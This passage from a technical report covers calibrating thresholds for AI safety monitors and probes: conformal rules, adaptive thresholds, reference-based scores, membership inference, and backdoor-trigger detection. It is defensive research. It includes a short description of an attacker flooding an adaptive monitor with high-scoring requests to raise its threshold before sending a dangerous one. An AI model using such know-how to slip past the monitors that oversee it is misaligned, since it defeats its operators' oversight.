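The simplest way to make a relative score usable on single outputs is to keep the score unchanged and choose the threshold from real traffic. The operator scores outputs known to be acceptable and sets the threshold so that few of them exceed it. These outputs should come from the deployed product, because in the jailbreak tests described earlier, thresholds set on curated prompts flagged far too many prompts from real users.

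### The conformal rule

Split conformal calibration gives an exact recipe. Sort the scores of n acceptable outputs from lowest to highest. For a false positive limit α, take

threshold = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and flag only outputs that score strictly above it.

With 200 outputs and a limit of 1%, 201 × 0.99 is 198.99, which rounds up to 199, so the threshold is the 199th smallest score, or the second highest. The monitor flags a new acceptable output only if its score ranks first or second among all 201. If every rank is equally likely, the chance of that is 2/201, just under 1%.

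The same 200 outputs are too few for a limit of 0.1%. The rule would set the threshold at the 201st smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite and the monitor never flags anything. This limit requires at least 999 acceptable outputs, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them.

The argument works for any score, whatever its distribution, but it requires the new output and the calibration outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition, but a model update or a new group of users can break it. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) applies the rule to particle-physics measurements taken weeks apart. It assumes exchangeability and checks the assumption by measuring the false positive rate on separate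 clean data. Operators of AI monitors can do the same.

Setting a threshold is difficult when a score has few distinct values, because many acceptable outputs can tie for the highest one. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested a monitor that uses logs of agents' actions, not internal signals, to assign one of a limited number of risk levels. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the monitor raised no alarms in 25 of 48 test runs. Agents had reached the highest risk level on so many successful tasks that raising alarms even at that level alone would have exceeded the limit.

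### The limit holds only on average

The 2/201 figure is an average over all the sets of 200 outputs the operator might have drawn. Any one set may contain unusually few high scores, which makes the threshold too low. With 200 outputs and a 1% limit, the monitor's true false positive rate exceeds 1% about 40% of the time and exceeds 2% about 9% of the time.

Gao uses a stricter rule that picks a threshold only if there is 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit. The smallest number of independent acceptable examples that allows this is

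n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

which comes to 29 for a 10% limit, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Several attempts at the same task count as one example. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent examples, so the rule gave no threshold even at 10%, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

The extra confidence reduces detections. On medical text from the benchmark of McKenzie and colleagues, Gao had 69 acceptable examples. For a 5% limit, Gao's strict rule set the threshold at the highest of the 69 scores, and the probe caught 50% of high-stakes cases. The ordinary conformal rule would have chosen the third-highest score, which is also the threshold Gao's rule chose for a 10% limit. At that threshold, the probe caught 65% of high-stakes cases, with a false positive rate of only 2% on the test data.

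### Error rates in practice

The table shows the error rates of internal monitors on new data after researchers had fixed their thresholds. The refusal probe predicts whether a model will refuse a request, so its "detections" are refusals. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold at an ordinary percentile of the scores on about 1,000 prompts from real users, which at that sample size is nearly the same as using the conformal rule.

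| Monitor | Limit | Measured false positive rate | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, high-stakes medical text | 5% | 1.0% | 50% |
| Gao, high-stakes medical text | 10% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Gao, refusals of unseen requests | 5% | 1.8% | 71% |
| Gao, refusals of unseen requests | 10% | 6.4% | 77% |
| Gao, hijacked agents | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Gao, hijacked agents | 10% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Tehabsim and colleagues, 16 pairings of detector and model | 1% | 0.4–2.0% | 1–42% |

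Except for the hijacked agents at 10%, the measured rates were within the limit or close to it. The 2.0% in the last row is 10 flags among 500 prompts, where about five were expected. One result that high among 16 pairings is unsurprising. The detection rates vary far more than the false positive rates.

Thresholds for robots missed their false positive limits more often when the task changed. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a probe on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, to raise an alarm before the robot failed. They repeated the experiment 14 times with different tasks or training runs, for false positive limits between 10% and 50%. A conformal threshold based on the highest score in each successful episode met the limit in 57% to 71% of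 runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on unseen ones.

The result on familiar tasks is roughly consistent with a guarantee that holds on average, since the threshold based on 200 outputs also stays within its limit only about 60% of the time. The result on unseen tasks, however, comes from a failure of exchangeability.

Podolinsky and colleagues' own method, based on Learn-then-Test, sets a minimum for the share of failures detected in time as well as a limit on false positives. It tests candidate thresholds on labelled successes and failures, and keeps only those that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If none do, it gives no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs for false positive limits of 15% and above. In the remaining runs, both targets always held on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false positive limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the limit.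 Comparing these results with those for the conformal threshold is somewhat unfair, because they leave out the runs in which Learn-then-Test found no threshold, which were probably the hardest.

### What a false positive limit leaves out

A monitor can meet a limit on its overall false positive rate and still flag every acceptable output on a particular topic. For example, if 1% of acceptable outputs concern computer security, a monitor that flags all of them and nothing else has a false positive rate of exactly 1%.

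The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini shows a milder version of this. At one threshold, it flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless questions about security and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn security conversations. They deliberately accepted some of this difference by weighting errors on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as errors on harmless security prompts. But another probe, which took the maximum of a moving average over tokens, flagged 1.0% of ordinary prompts and 75% of the harmless multi-turn security conversations.

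The limit also does not guarantee how many bad outputs the monitor catches. At a 1% limit, a monitor that assigns scores at random satisfies the conformal rule but catches only 1% of bad outputs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) finds that calibrating a single threshold is simple and effective, but notes that the quality of the signal limits how well the resulting monitor performs.

Another difficulty is that the rule needs acceptable outputs, but real traffic may contain the failures the monitor is meant to find. Suppose an operator scores 10,000 unlabelled outputs, of which 200 are bad, and the monitor scores every bad output higher than every acceptable one. With a 1% limit, the threshold is the 100th-highest score. The monitor would then miss half of the bad outputs, even though it separates the two groups perfectly.

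Failures in the calibration data therefore tend to make the threshold too high. In the normal model without offsets (d = 2 and W = 1), a threshold set on clean data at a 1% limit catches 37% of bad outputs. The catch rate falls to 32% if 1% of the calibration outputs are bad, and to 17% if 5% are bad.

Fixing this requires labelling only the highest-scoring outputs, because they determine the threshold. In the example with 200 bad outputs, a reviewer could read down from the top of the list, discard the bad outputs, and stop after about 100 acceptable ones. That takes roughly 300 reviews instead of 10,000. Discarding high-scoring outputs without reading them would be a mistake, because the threshold falls each time the operator assumes that everything above it is bad, removes those outputs and recalibrates.

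### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An operator can protect individual topics by calibrating a separate threshold for each. *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns AI agents that people control through brain signals, calibrates one for each route a command can take. The conformal argument applies within each group, so each group has its own guarantee. The paper also reports that false acceptances exceed the limit when the guarantee's conditions no longer hold.

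Each group also needs its own calibration data. A 1% false-alarm limit requires at least 99 acceptable outputs per group, or 4,950 for 50 topics. A 0.1% limit raises that total to 49,950. In Gao's hijacking tests, a text-only monitor with a 5% limit flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those involving the messaging app Slack. The Slack figure came from two false alarms, too few to calibrate a separate threshold with any confidence.

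In the worked example with an offset spread of B = 3, a single threshold with a 1% false positive rate catches 4.5% of bad outputs. If differences between topics account for eight-ninths of the variance in offsets, setting a separate threshold for each topic reduces the spread to 1 and raises the catch rate to 18%. Removing the remaining spread would require finer groups, eventually one per prompt, and a new prompt would have no calibration data. Grouping by broad topic can also help much less than in this example, as Schwarz's matched requests suggested.

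Using the same false positive rate for every group can also waste review time. If failures almost never occur in date-handling code, reviewers would find more of them by checking extra database code than by checking a flagged 1% of date-handling code.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Sometimes the operator knows how new traffic will differ from the calibration data. Suppose the operator moves Kramár and colleagues' selected probe to a product where half of the harmless prompts are single-turn security questions. At the same threshold, the probe's false positive rate would be the average of 0.7% and 6.7%, or 3.7%.

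Weighted conformal calibration corrects for such a change. It weights each calibration output by dividing that kind of output's share of the new traffic by its share of the calibration set. If the calibration set has 900 ordinary prompts and 100 security questions, and the new traffic is half and half, each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each security question gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The operator then adds up the weights from the highest score down, and stops before the running sum exceeds the limit multiplied by the total weight. Both the running sum and the total include the new output's own weight.

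Weighting makes the threshold less precise. A few heavily weighted security questions can determine its value, and the 1,000 calibration outputs give only about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. Weighting also assumes that security questions in the new product score like those in the calibration data. If they come from a different profession or use a new chat template, the weights don't correct for the difference. A kind of prompt absent from the calibration data can't be given any weight.

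Even calibration data that perfectly matches the traffic corrects only the threshold. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) calibrated a network traffic classifier on data altered in the same way as the test data. This corrected the error rate but could not restore the model's ranking of the possible labels. When the right label ranked low, the system could include it only by listing more candidates.

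### Adjusting the threshold as traffic arrives

If traffic keeps changing, the operator can adjust the threshold after every output. Gibbs and Candès introduced the best-known method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a version that moves the threshold directly:

new threshold = old threshold + η · (alarm − α)

Here "alarm" is 1 if the monitor flagged the output and 0 if it did not, and η sets the step size. With α = 1% and η = 0.1, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.099 and each unflagged output lowers it by 0.001. It takes 99 unflagged outputs to undo one alarm, so the threshold settles only where the monitor flags about 1% of outputs.

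Adding up all the steps over T outputs shows that the threshold's total change equals η times the number of alarms in excess of αT. If the threshold stays within a range of width D, then

|alarm rate − α| ≤ D / (η · T)

With D = 10 and 100,000 outputs, the alarm rate is within 0.1 percentage points of 1%. This holds for any sequence of scores, even if the scores are not exchangeable.

But the formula controls the rate of all alarms, not the rate of false alarms. To control the false alarm rate, someone has to find out whether each output was acceptable, and the operator has to update the threshold only on the acceptable ones. Without that feedback, the method adjusts the threshold to a rise in failures as it would to any other change in traffic.

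Atarmla calculates how much warning the monitor still gives. If a fault suddenly raises every score by δ, the monitor gives about δ/η extra alarms and then returns to its usual rate. With δ = 2 and η = 0.1, that is 20 alarms, however long the fault lasts. If scores rise gradually by c per output, the alarm rate increases by c/η. With c = 0.0001 and the same η, the alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1% and is still 1.1% after 50,000 outputs, when scores have risen by 5 points.

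An attacker could exploit this by sending twenty requests with very high scores, which would raise the threshold by about 2. It would then take nearly 2,000 outputs scoring below the threshold to bring it back down. A dangerous request sent soon after the first twenty would be more likely to get through.

Reviewing every alarm removes much of the problem when failures are rare. The operator can exclude the confirmed failures and estimate the false alarm rate from the confirmed false alarms and the unflagged outputs, treating the latter as acceptable because nearly all of them are. The attacker's requests then no longer move the threshold. However, reviews take time, so the threshold lags behind the traffic. Reviewing alarms also doesn't reveal the failures that the monitor missed, so the operator still can't tell whether detection is getting worse. The only direct way to find out is to review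 a random sample of unflagged outputs, like the one an auditor needs.

### Turning scores into probabilities

An operator who wants to weigh the costs of different errors needs a probability of failure, and two standard methods produce one from labelled outputs. Platt scaling fits a sigmoid curve:

probability of failure = σ(a · score + c)

It chooses the two numbers a and c that best fit the labels. In the normal model without offsets, with half of all outputs bad, the right values are a = 2 and c = −2. A score of 1 then means a 50% chance of failure, and a score of 2 means an 88% chance.

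With an offset spread of 3, the right values become a = 0.2 and c = −0.2. A score of 2 now gives only a 55% probability that the response is bad, because most differences between scores come from the prompts. These probabilities are correct on average across prompts but can be badly wrong for a given prompt. A typical acceptable response to a prompt with an offset of 6 scores 6, which Platt scaling converts to 73%. A typical bad response to a prompt with an offset of 0 scores 2, which it converts to 55%. If the offsets were known, the probabilities would be 12% for the acceptable response and 88% for the bad one.

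Isotonic regression sorts the outputs by score and finds the best-fitting probabilities that never decrease as the score rises, without assuming any particular curve. The usual algorithm starts with each output as its own group, with a value of 1 for bad or 0 for acceptable. Wherever a lower-scoring group has a higher average than the next group up, the algorithm merges the two and gives them their combined average.

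Sorted from lowest score to highest, the eight programs in the first section's table have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. After merging, the algorithm gives the safe date converter a probability of 0, the vulnerable login form 1, and the six programs in between 0.5. The original scores ranked every vulnerable program above its safe version, but the new probabilities do so for only two of the four pairs and tie the other two.

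The safe login form scored 0.8 and the vulnerable search page scored 0.4. A single increasing map from scores to probabilities can stretch, compress or merge scores, but it can't reverse their order, so it gives the login form a probability at least as high as the search page's. It therefore can't remove an offset that put the two pages in the wrong order.

A physics benchmark gives a small example of such an offset. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) trained a probe to predict whether irrelevant details in a problem would lower a model's confidence in the right answer. On 15 new sets of problems, the pooled AUROC was 0.820, but it was 0.667 among the five sets with one kind of irrelevant detail and 0.688 among the ten with another. The pooled figure was higher because the probe's scores ran high for one kind and low for the other. A single map fitted to all 15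 sets would keep the gap between the two kinds' scores in the same direction.

Since the map preserves the order, it also doesn't improve the trade-off between false alarms and detections. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compared conformal thresholds with thresholds chosen after isotonic regression or temperature scaling, which is similar to Platt scaling but fits only the slope. The classifiers were language models that judged text, not probes. For Claude Sonnet 4, the conformal threshold reduced the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, and the share of bad items caught fell by 6.3 percentage points. Both rates fell because the threshold was stricter, and the classifier was no better at telling good items from bad.

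### Retraining the probe or moving the threshold

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as when a user asks for medical advice. They used about 8,000 synthetic examples for training and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, caught 55%.

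The 43% was already measured at a threshold giving a 1% false positive rate on the test data, so the operator could catch more only by accepting more false alarms or improving the score itself. A single mapping from scores to probabilities would not correct the scores for every collection either. The probe mostly understated the stakes, but the size of the error varied between collections and was especially large for the mental health conversations.

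For four of the collections, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had separate labelled examples from the same source, half of them high-stakes, and continued training the probe on some of these. They report that 32 examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it to more than 0.97, above that of the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

All of that gain comes from changing the probe's weights, since moving a threshold would have left the AUROC at 0.91. The researchers report the gain only as AUROC, so it is uncertain how many more cases the retrained probe would catch at a 1% false positive rate. If scores for both classes were normally distributed with equal spreads, AUROCs of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97 would correspond to catching about 33%, 45% and 63% of cases at that rate. These figures are only a rough guide, because the original probe did better than this model predicts from its AUROC.

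The same examples would have been much less useful for setting a threshold. Only 16 of the 32 were low-stakes, and under the conformal rule, 16 acceptable examples can support a limit no stricter than 1/17, or about 6%. The set of 256 contains 128 low-stakes examples, enough for a 1% limit if the threshold is set at their highest score.

An operator can't use the same examples to retrain the probe and to set its threshold. Training pushes the scores of the low-stakes examples down, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new conversations. Retraining can also shift the scores of all outputs, which makes the old threshold unreliable. The operator therefore has to retrain on one set of labelled examples, freeze the probe, and then set a new threshold using acceptable outputs that were not in the training set.

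## Giving a comparative score a reference point

When a prompt offset puts two outputs in the wrong order, an operator has to change the score itself, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order. The operator does this by comparing each output with something that has the same offset. The reference can be other responses to the same prompt, an earlier version of the output, a second model or a set of examples. Developers can also build a reference point into training, for instance by letting people reject all the answers they are shown.

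### Subtracting the scores of other responses

The most direct correction is to have the model write m more responses to the same prompt and subtract their average score:

adjusted score = score − average score of the m references

Both terms contain the prompt offset, so it cancels. The references add noise with variance W²/m. If all the references are acceptable, adjusted scores average 0 for acceptable responses and d for bad ones, with a standard deviation of W·√(1 + 1/m).

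In the worked example (d = 2, W = 1, B = 3), four references reduce the standard deviation from 3.16 to 1.12. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate drops from 7.36 to 2.60, and the monitor catches about 30% of bad outputs instead of 4.5%.

| References per prompt | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 16 | 35% |
| Unlimited | 37% |

The ceiling of 37% is what the same monitor would catch if there were no offsets.

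Subtraction replaces the offset variance, B², with the references' noise, W²/m, so it lowers the catch rate when offsets are small. With no offsets, one reference lowers the catch rate from 37% to 18%. With B = 1, one reference changes nothing, because the noise it adds equals the offset variance it removes. The operator can do better by subtracting only a fraction, B² / (B² + W²/m), of the references' average. With B = 1 and one reference, that fraction is a half, and the catch rate rises from 18% to 24%.

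All these figures assume that the references are acceptable, but an operator usually can't be sure of that. An operator who knew that four responses were acceptable could simply release one of them. The next table shows what happens to a bad response when some of its four references are also bad.

| Bad references out of four | Chance of flagging the bad response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 16% |
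| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 4 | 1% |

If a model writes five login forms and all five let attackers in, subtraction removes the evidence of the flaw along with the offset. The monitor then flags each form 1% of the time, the same rate as for a safe form.

Comparing a problem's programs with each other can't show whether they all passed or all failed, and such unanimous results can be very common. Miglani and colleagues subtracted each problem's average activation from the activations of its programs, which for a linear probe has the same effect as subtracting the average score. One of their samples had 120 programming problems with five programs each. In 101 of them, all five programs passed or all five failed. The probe's high within-problem AUROC covers only the other 19, which had both passing and failing programs.

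Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the same blind spot in factual questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Semantic entropy, one of the detectors they tested, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The definition explains much of that drop, since an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

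References also add a lot of computation, because with four of them the model writes five responses for every one it delivers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) states that detectors that rely on sampling need at least five extra generations per prompt. Generating references only for outputs with high raw scores would save little computation in the worked example, where a threshold that keeps 90% of bad outputs also keeps 74% of acceptable ones.

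Subtracting the offset suits blocking better than auditing. The offset is useful for an audit when prompts differ in how often their responses fail, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that removing it made selection across prompts worse.

### Comparing with a known-good version

When someone edits a function that a reviewer has approved, the approved version is already available as a reference. A monitor can subtract the old version's score from the new one's and flag large increases. But if the old version was vulnerable, a small difference may only mean that the new one is equally vulnerable.

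The paired win-rate gives a rough idea of how well this would work. If harmless edits change the score as much as harmful ones do, apart from the quality effect, then

TPR at 1% FPR = Φ( Φ⁻¹(paired win-rate) − 2.33 )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into standard deviations. A win-rate of 82%, the best that Cichoń and Dmitruk found for vulnerable functions and their fixes, corresponds to catching 8% of harmful edits. A win-rate of 93% corresponds to 20%, and catching 90% would take a win-rate of about 99.98%. A known-good reference therefore makes zero meaningful without making the signal strong enough for a strict alarm.

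The real figures could be better or worse, because pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions don't show how much a harmless edit moves the score. Measuring that would require pairs in which both versions are safe.

### Reference models in membership inference

Privacy researchers have faced a similar problem in membership inference, where an attacker or auditor tries to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Models usually assign higher probabilities to examples they trained on, so the simplest test applies the same probability threshold to every example. This fails because some examples are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them.

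Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, removed this difficulty with reference models, which they trained on other data from the same source:

calibrated score = target model's score − average score of the reference models

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right label. An easy example that the target model never saw might score −0.1 on both the target and the reference, for a difference of 0. A hard example from the training data might score −1 on the target and −3 on the reference, for a difference of 2. Ranking by the calibrated score, which is this difference, instead of the raw target score moves the training example from second to first.

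After this correction, the threshold with the best accuracy was often just above zero, and Watson and colleagues suggest such a value as a default. On the image collection CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC of a gradient-based score from 0.678 to 0.787, but on CIFAR-100, which has more categories, it lowered the AUROC of a confidence score from 0.852 to 0.707.

Later attacks estimate the spread of reference scores as well as their average. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) compares the target model's score on an example with the distribution of scores from models that didn't train on it. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tested a substitute that takes less compute because it scores similar examples, or neighbours, on the target model instead of training reference models. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 training examples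 detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| How the target model was trained | One threshold for all examples | Neighbours | Reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy protection | 23% | 85% | 97% |
| With RelaxLoss, a practical defence | 1% | 21% | 69% |
| With differential privacy, a formal guarantee | 0.7% | 2.5% | 12% |

The researchers used an image generator to make the neighbours, which were variations of each image, and scored them on an early version of the target model. They chose the early version that revealed the most and report the best result over several generator settings, so an auditor without such tuning might do worse. On unprotected CIFAR-100 models, all three methods detected at least 99%, which left little room for the references to improve detection.

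Comparing an image with its neighbours can fail in a similar way to comparing sampled responses. If the model memorized an image, a near-copy also gets a high score, and subtracting that score removes the evidence of memorization. If the neighbour is too different, its score no longer shows how difficult the original was. Rita and colleagues found no reliable way to choose in advance how different the neighbour should be.

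Other work shows limits that adding reference models doesn't overcome. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) finds that subtracting a reference score raises the scores of some hard examples outside the training data, so they overlap more with the scores of training examples. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters, using more than 4,000 reference models trained for the study. AUROC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Increasing the number of reference models from one to eight improved AUROC by 13.3%, but increasing it from 128 to 256 improved AUROC by only 0.2%.

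Hayes and colleagues got a much larger gain by changing how the target was trained. Training a small model on half as many examples, each seen twice, raised AUROC from 0.620 to 0.744. Although references can remove differences in difficulty, they can't strengthen a signal that is barely present in the model.

Training reference models is sometimes unnecessary. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it started from. Each query takes one pass through each model, whereas an earlier attack based on neighbouring texts needed about 101 passes.

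### When a second model helps a monitor

The precedent applies only partly to monitoring. Whether an example was in the training data depends on the model, so a second model trained without that example is a clean reference. But a security hole is in the code itself, so running probes on two models over the same vulnerable function should raise both scores, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the signal.

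Tan and colleagues therefore added the scores. They gave each answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's activations, and combined the two:

combined score = (1 − λ) · first model's probe score + λ · second model's probe score

This helped because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The combination raised AUROC on self-consistent errors in all eight tests with matching training data, from a range of 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

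Here the second model is another judge, often a better one. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked answers from a 7-billion-parameter one, the best λ was 1, which gives the first model's probe no weight. Adding the scores also doesn't cancel a prompt offset. Tan and colleagues report only AUROC, so the experiment doesn't show whether the combined score works at a fixed threshold.

A second model is a better reference for behaviour that training has added. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) looks for backdoors, which make a model obey harmful requests when a secret phrase appears. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the change has the largest effect, keeping 20 for each of two weight matrices per layer. For every token, it measures how closely the activation aligns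 with each direction and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen in normal traffic.

In nine setups, the method flagged 93% to 100% of completions with a trigger, with a false positive rate below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan set the normal range on WildChat and UltraChat conversations, so the test used simulated traffic and a real cutoff. When they used the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

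Guaranteeing so few false positives in theory requires a lot of normal traffic. Among n exchangeable inputs, the newest has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along any one direction. With t directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so bringing this bound down to 1% would take 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input may fall outside the previous range along many directions at once.

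The monitor also extends its range after each alarm, so the same trigger may go undetected the second time unless the operator prevents the extension for confirmed attacks. Because the directions come from what fine-tuning changed, the method is not a general test for insecure code or false answers that the base model would also have produced.

### Fixed anchor examples

An operator could instead keep a bank of anchors, which are examples with known labels, and compare new outputs with them. Subtracting one fixed anchor's score from every output's score has the same effect as moving the threshold, so it doesn't remove prompt offsets. But anchors can correct a shift that affects all scores equally, such as one from a new chat template, if the operator rescores them after each change and subtracts their new average.

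Anchors have to resemble the output to reduce prompt offsets. In the earlier example, where topics account for eight-ninths of the variance in offsets, a separate threshold for each topic raised the catch rate from 4.5% to 18%. Subtracting the average score of 20 acceptable anchors on the same topic and using one shared threshold raises it to 17%. With 50 topics, this method takes 1,000 anchors plus at least 99 other acceptable outputs to set the threshold, while separate 1% thresholds take 4,950 outputs. It needs fewer outputs because estimating an average takes less data than estimating an extreme percentile, but it requires acceptable scores to have the same spread in every topic.

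*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examines evaluations in which a language model compares every candidate system with one anchor system. The choice of anchor affected reliability about as much as the choice of judge. An anchor that beats or loses to nearly every candidate can't separate the candidates from each other. The paper advises against anchors when there are three or fewer systems to compare, or when a natural baseline exists.

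The prompts used to build a probe raise a similar problem. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), directions for the same concept differed more between two wordings of the prompt than between two halves of the data under the same wording. The ranking of the models also changed with the wording. Averaging over many wordings could fix this, but averaging over more test items couldn't. The paper also recommends scoring a direction without relevant content, to show how large a score can be when there is nothing to detect.

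A reference point cannot fix a probe that no longer ranks hazardous examples above harmless ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) trained safety probes for vision-language models on one benchmark and tested them on another. Setting the threshold on harmless examples from the new benchmark brought the false positive rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 configurations, although the paper used the same examples to set and test the threshold. The probes then caught only 6% to 14% of hazards on average. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, caught no more than 15%, while probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%.

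### Letting people reject every answer

Bradley–Terry training leaves the level of a reward open because people only say which answer is better. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add what economists call an outside option, which lets a labeller reject all the answers. With J answers, the model sets

chance of choosing answer i = e^(Rᵢ) / (1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J))

chance of rejecting all = 1 / (1 + e^(R₁) + … + e^(R_J))

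Here Rᵢ is the quality of answer i minus the labeller's standard for that prompt. The 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option, whose reward is fixed at 0. Training fits the rewards to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

The next table shows how rejections reveal the absolute level of the rewards. The two rewards differ by 2 in every row, so Bradley–Terry predicts the same choice probabilities for each.

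| Rewards | First answer chosen | Second answer chosen | Both rejected | First preferred under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 88% |
| 1 and −1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 88% |
| −1 and −3 | 26% | 4% | 71% | 88% |

Dividing the first formula by the second and taking the logarithm gives

Rᵢ = log(chance of choosing answer i) − log(chance of rejecting all)

so adding a constant to every reward now changes the predictions. Zero has a definite meaning too. If a labeller sees one answer with a reward of 0, the labeller accepts it half the time. That is a reasonable boundary for whether people like an answer, but far too lenient for releasing code that might be dangerous.

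When only one answer is offered, the formula reduces to a sigmoid and the labels become "accept" or "reject". Including the outside option therefore lets us collect absolute labels alongside comparisons. A probe that already trains on individual labels of safe and vulnerable code would benefit less from it.

Resampling the data can easily make the zero point wrong. Suppose labellers choose each of two answers 40% of the time and reject both 20% of the time, and a developer resamples the data so that rejections make up half of it. By Rho and Lee's formula, every reward then falls by log 4, or about 1.39. An answer with a true reward of 1 gets −0.39 and looks unacceptable, although the ranking of answers hasn't changed.

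Rho and Lee used this reward to study best-of-N, where the highest-scoring answer can still be bad. They counted false acceptances, in which the selected answer scored above zero but was unacceptable. With ordinary best-of-N, these rose from 104 with one answer per prompt to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the selected answers improved.

The guardrail raises the threshold as the number of answers grows. It sets the threshold from the scores of answers to hard prompts, for which the model rarely produces anything acceptable. If F(0) is the share of those answers that score below zero, the threshold for the best of N answers is set so that a share F(0)^(1/N) of those answers score below it. If F(0) is 90%, the threshold for 32 answers is at about the 99.7th percentile. The best of 32 independent answers to a hard prompt then passes 10% of the time, the same rate as a single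 answer with a threshold of zero.

In the main test, the system wrote 16 answers and released the best one if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise it wrote 16 more and released the best of all 32 if that scored above 0.748. If it didn't, the system could decline to answer.

| | Ordinary best-of-32 | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable winners accepted | 210 | 63 |
| Acceptable winners accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
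| Acceptable winners rejected | 74 | 548 |
| Share of unacceptable winners accepted | 54.1% | 15.8% |
| Share of acceptable winners accepted | 95.4% | 65.7% |

The guardrail cut false acceptances by 70%, but it also rejected an additional 474 acceptable winners, about three for each false acceptance it avoided. (Rho and Lee describe 1,000 test prompts, though the counts add up to 2,000.) Any stricter threshold would have reduced false acceptances, so measuring how much the outside option contributed would require a comparison with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward that has its own calibrated threshold.

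The setting was narrow. A language model with 270 million parameters continued the openings of film reviews, and an answer was acceptable if a sentiment classifier found it more positive than negative. The same classifier replaced human labellers, with random noise added from exactly the distribution that the reward model assumes. The outside option scored 0 for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test the most useful claim for prompt offsets, that rejections can reveal a standard that varies from prompt to prompt.

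Some human data of this kind already exists. Rho and Lee point out that labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference could mark both answers as invalid, but its developers removed those cases before training. One could also train a linear probe with the same likelihood, since the constant b no longer cancels. Rho and Lee tested only a reward model, so we don't know how reliably a fixed threshold would work for a probe trained this way.

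### Building scores from many comparisons

Comparisons can also link prompts. If people or models compare only answers to the same prompt, the scores for each prompt include a separate unknown constant. Once comparisons connect all the prompts, the scores share one constant and can rank outputs across prompts.

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, applied this to confidence. They showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which one it was more confident about. After 5 to 15 such comparisons per question, they turned the results into scores using rating methods such as Elo, which is used in chess. Elo raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's after each comparison, and changes them more when the result is surprising.

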